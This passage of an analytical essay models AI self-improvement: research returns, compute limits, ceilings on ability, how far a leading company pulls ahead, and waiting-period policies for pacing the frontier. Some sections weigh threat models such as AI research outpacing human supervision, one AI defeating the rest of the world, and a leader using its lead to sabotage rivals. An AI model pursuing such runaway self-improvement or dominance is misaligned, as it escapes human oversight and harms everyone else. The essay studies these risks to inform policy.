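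In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill are more pessimistic about the case where σ is exactly 1. They estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of the research input, so labour alone gets a third of the usual returns. This cuts their central estimate of r for language models to about 0.6, well below the level needed for acceleration. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller allowance for computing power.

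Much of this disagreement depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that a key crux is whether improvements found in small models also work in larger ones. If researchers can learn what they need from models a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that much of the measured progress may come from a few changes that help more at larger scales, which would make them hard to find in small experiments.

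Forethought offers some historical evidence that progress doesn't strictly require large experiments. Over the previous decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so researchers could run fewer experiments at close to full size, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow. This is strong evidence against a σ of zero, because at zero, hiring more researchers could not have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against a value such as 0.7, since companies were hiring quickly at the time.

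Whitfill and Wu have since joined a larger group that calls their 2025 findings inconclusive. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) propose that companies randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their research would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

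The number of chips won't stay fixed over a takeoff that lasts for years, either. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable AI brings in money for more chips. Local opposition can slow this growth, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI systems that do research also compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

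Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculated that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff estimate that AI has made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that estimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% a point.

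This figure could also help show whether a bottleneck is getting worse. If a chip shortage were increasingly holding research back, each point should add less to productivity than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues think each point has recently been adding more, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

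## What a distant ceiling still decides

The reply's fourth premise is that the passage from the human level, H, to the far-superhuman threshold, S, is what matters for takeoff. A ceiling far above S hardly lengthens that passage. But AI would probably keep improving beyond S, and what happened then would depend heavily on where the ceiling was.

### Top speed

Suppose growth accelerates with p = 2 and there is a ceiling at K:

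dA/dt = gA²(1 − A/K).

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, gA(1 − A/K). This rises at first, because a more able system improves faster, and then falls as the ceiling takes effect. It peaks at gK/4, when ability is half the ceiling, so a ceiling ten times higher makes the peak growth rate ten times higher. The table shows this effect for a system whose growth rate at the human level would double its ability in a year.

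| Ceiling | Time from 1 to 100 | Doubling time at 100 | Doubling time at top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.2 months | 4.1 days | 35 hours |
| 10,000 | 17.1 months | 3.7 days | 3.5 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 17.1 months | 3.7 days | 2 minutes |

The three systems are almost indistinguishable up to S, and then differ enormously.

We shouldn't expect AI ability to double every two minutes, because no company could train and test a new model that fast. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought puts the theoretical maximum at about 100 times the recent pace, or roughly one doubling of effective compute a day. A thousandfold gain would then take ten days, compared with three years at the recent rate of about tenfold a year. Forethought thinks daily doubling is conceivable because developers can make and test some improvements to a finished model quickly, and because a population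 of fruit flies, and so the number of fly brains, can double in days. It concedes that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs as a chip can, and that the quick improvements to finished models would run out.

With p = 2, the top speed is K/4 times the starting speed, so any ceiling above 400 would let the system reach Forethought's maximum. Raising the ceiling further would prolong the fast period but not speed up progress. At one doubling a day, each tenfold increase in the ceiling adds a little over three days.

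Forethought also says that if the physical limits are very high, both the final level of ability and the maximum pace of progress "could be extreme". The maximum pace would be extreme only if growth accelerates strongly. When p is above 1, the top speed is proportional to K^(p − 1). If the returns to research, r, are 1.2 and the exponent for duplicated effort, λ, is 0.6, then p is only 1.1, and a tenfold higher ceiling raises the top speed by just 26%. A ceiling twelve orders of magnitude up would then allow a top speed about 11 times the starting speed, compared with 250 billion times if p were 2. If p is 1 or less, the percentage growth rate is highest at the start, and a higher ceiling doesn't raise it noticeably.

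### Where the process ends

Ord notes that people who discuss self-improving AI sometimes assume it would keep improving until it reached the limits of intelligence, and then predict its behaviour as if it were omniscient or perfectly rational. If it stopped improving much earlier, those predictions could be badly wrong, even if it were far more intelligent than any human.

Codes are a good example. A cipher with a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. Even if a computer ran on the Sun's entire output and each guess used only the energy that Landauer's limit requires to erase one bit at room temperature, trying every key would take about 3 × 10²² years. An omniscient being would know the key, but a system a million times as able as a person would have to find a flaw in the cipher or steal the key, and people can at least make theft harder. Someone who planned for omniscience might give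 up on defences that would have worked.

The source of the ceiling matters as well as its height. If physics sets the ceiling, two self-improving systems with the same resources should end up about equally able, however they started. If the ceiling comes from the design of the first system, as Ord thinks it might, an early choice of algorithm could affect what AI can do long after takeoff.

Even a temporary ceiling can affect later progress. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves a thousandfold and then slows down, and further rapid progress has to wait for better chips and more factories. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in designing and making chips, so hardware is already improving quickly before software noticeably slows down. If S meant a hundredfold gain in software, both ceilings would be well above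 it. They would barely affect when AI reached S, but could change the timing of later progress by years.

### Whether rivals can catch up

The ceiling also affects how much a lead matters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Ord warns that self-improvement would turn such a lead into a larger gap in ability, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Forethought also thinks a single company could end up with power if the explosion is large enough for the leader to pull very far ahead.

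The growth law with p = 2 shows how the size of the gap depends on the ceiling. Suppose two companies with the same ceiling follow that law, again starting at a pace of one doubling a year. One is three months behind the other, and they don't copy each other.

| Ceiling | Leader's greatest advantage | Time the leader is over 100 times as able |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 times | none |
| 100 | 12 times | none |
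| 1,000 | 163 times | about 5 weeks |
| 10,000 | about 1,700 times | about 12 weeks |

The lead is three months in every row. If ability grew exponentially instead, doubling once a year, that lead would never give more than a 19% advantage, wherever the ceiling was.

In all these cases the gap eventually closes. Once the leader is near the ceiling it has little left to gain, and three months later the follower has nearly the same ability. If the leader's ceiling came from its own design, a follower with a better design could overtake it. But a high ceiling gives the leader longer to act while the follower is far behind. A company that was 100 times as able as its nearest rival for 12 weeks might use the time to buy up chips or sabotage the rival, which might then never catch up.

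Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to national economies. If all countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. If larger economies grow faster, the largest pulls away and might eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output. But the countries left behind could trade with one another and grow as a bloc, so the leader would need to start with more than half of world output to pull away.

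Forethought finds the objection that followers can copy the leader most convincing. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by including a graph in the announcement that showed how performance rose with computing power. Forethought thinks the leading country would need a large, coordinated effort to prevent such copying. A ceiling makes copying more effective, because a leader that has stopped improving can't stay ahead by finding something new.

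A company may be unable to compete even if its AI is as capable as its rival's, though. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. In thousands of simulations with different assumptions, an early lead sometimes faded and sometimes grew into lasting dominance. An intelligence explosion was one route to dominance, but a leader could also learn from using its AI more widely or invest its profits in more hardware. So a company whose AI had reached a ceiling might keep pulling ahead because it owned more chips and factories.

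Sytsma finds that a follower gains most by acting while the gap to the leader is small, and that interventions do little once an intelligence explosion is under way. But the model's equations are linear, so they include no ceiling that might stall the leader. Sytsma also assumes that AI can do all human work and that people can deploy it reliably.

### How high the threshold should be

Whether a ceiling is far enough away depends on what S is for. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes measuring takeoff by its effect on physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year if AI did all their intellectual work.

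Someone who worries about losing control of AI research might choose a much lower threshold than 100. The AI Futures Project uses a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that AI will probably reach this milestone in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A ceiling at ten times the human level would prevent a takeoff to 100 but would probably barely delay this milestone.

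Ord's example of research at ten times the human pace, which would already bring many of the dangers, doesn't require AI to be more intelligent than people. If λ is 0.6, 46 times as many researchers of the same quality would make progress ten times as fast, provided they had enough chips for their experiments. A company could get those researchers by running more copies of an AI that was only as good as its human staff. Even a ceiling exactly at the human level, which would defeat the reply's second premise, might therefore leave much of the danger in place. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which is still well short of ten times.

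At the other extreme, S could mean doing more research than all of humanity combined. If all eight billion people were researchers as good as the best, then with the same allowance for duplicated effort, they would together make progress about 900,000 times as fast as one of them. A ceiling of 10,000 is far above S if S is 100, but a single system at that ceiling could not match humanity. To matter as little as a ceiling of 1,000 does when S is 100, the ceiling would have to be ten times S, or about nine million times the human level. The physical estimates may leave room for that, but they cover only computing and efficiency, and nobody knows how much ability those would produce.

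People who disagree about whether the ceiling matters may therefore agree about where it is but worry about different dangers. Someone asking when AI research might become too fast for people to supervise can use a low threshold. Someone asking whether one AI could defeat the rest of the world needs a higher threshold, and has more reason to care about the ceiling.

### Policies that act on pace

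Governments can influence how quickly companies approach a ceiling set by physics, although they can't move it. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Falling generation times would be a warning that progress might accelerate, even if nobody knew where it would stop.

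Amodei wants to directly slow the loop in which AI models improve their successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for legislation, including a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei opposes a general pause.

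An equation with a delay, which Ord suggests as another way to model generation times, shows why a wait might help:

dA/dt = g·A(t − w).

Here the pace of research depends on the ability AI had a time w earlier. If ability would double every year without this wait, a wait of 60 days makes each doubling take about 11% longer. If it would double every month, the same wait makes each doubling take two months, and if it would double every week, about four weeks. The wait therefore slows progress by the largest factor when progress would otherwise be fastest. This holds whether the ceiling is at 1,000 or a million, as long as AI is still far below it.

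In more detailed models, waiting periods cause modest delays. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the delay to superintelligence using the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. The delay is short because companies would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland supports the idea but wants longer waits, and would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than block models above certain levels of capability.

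Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait, which would delay superintelligence by 37 days, according to Gould and Bostock. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström dismisses the offer as hopelessly inadequate (Häggström, 2026). Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

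A company that waited alone could lose its lead. If a 60-day rule delayed the leader by 126 days, and a rival three months behind ignored the rule, the rival would reach superintelligence about five weeks before the leader. A law that bound every American company would avoid this problem within the United States, but not with China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.
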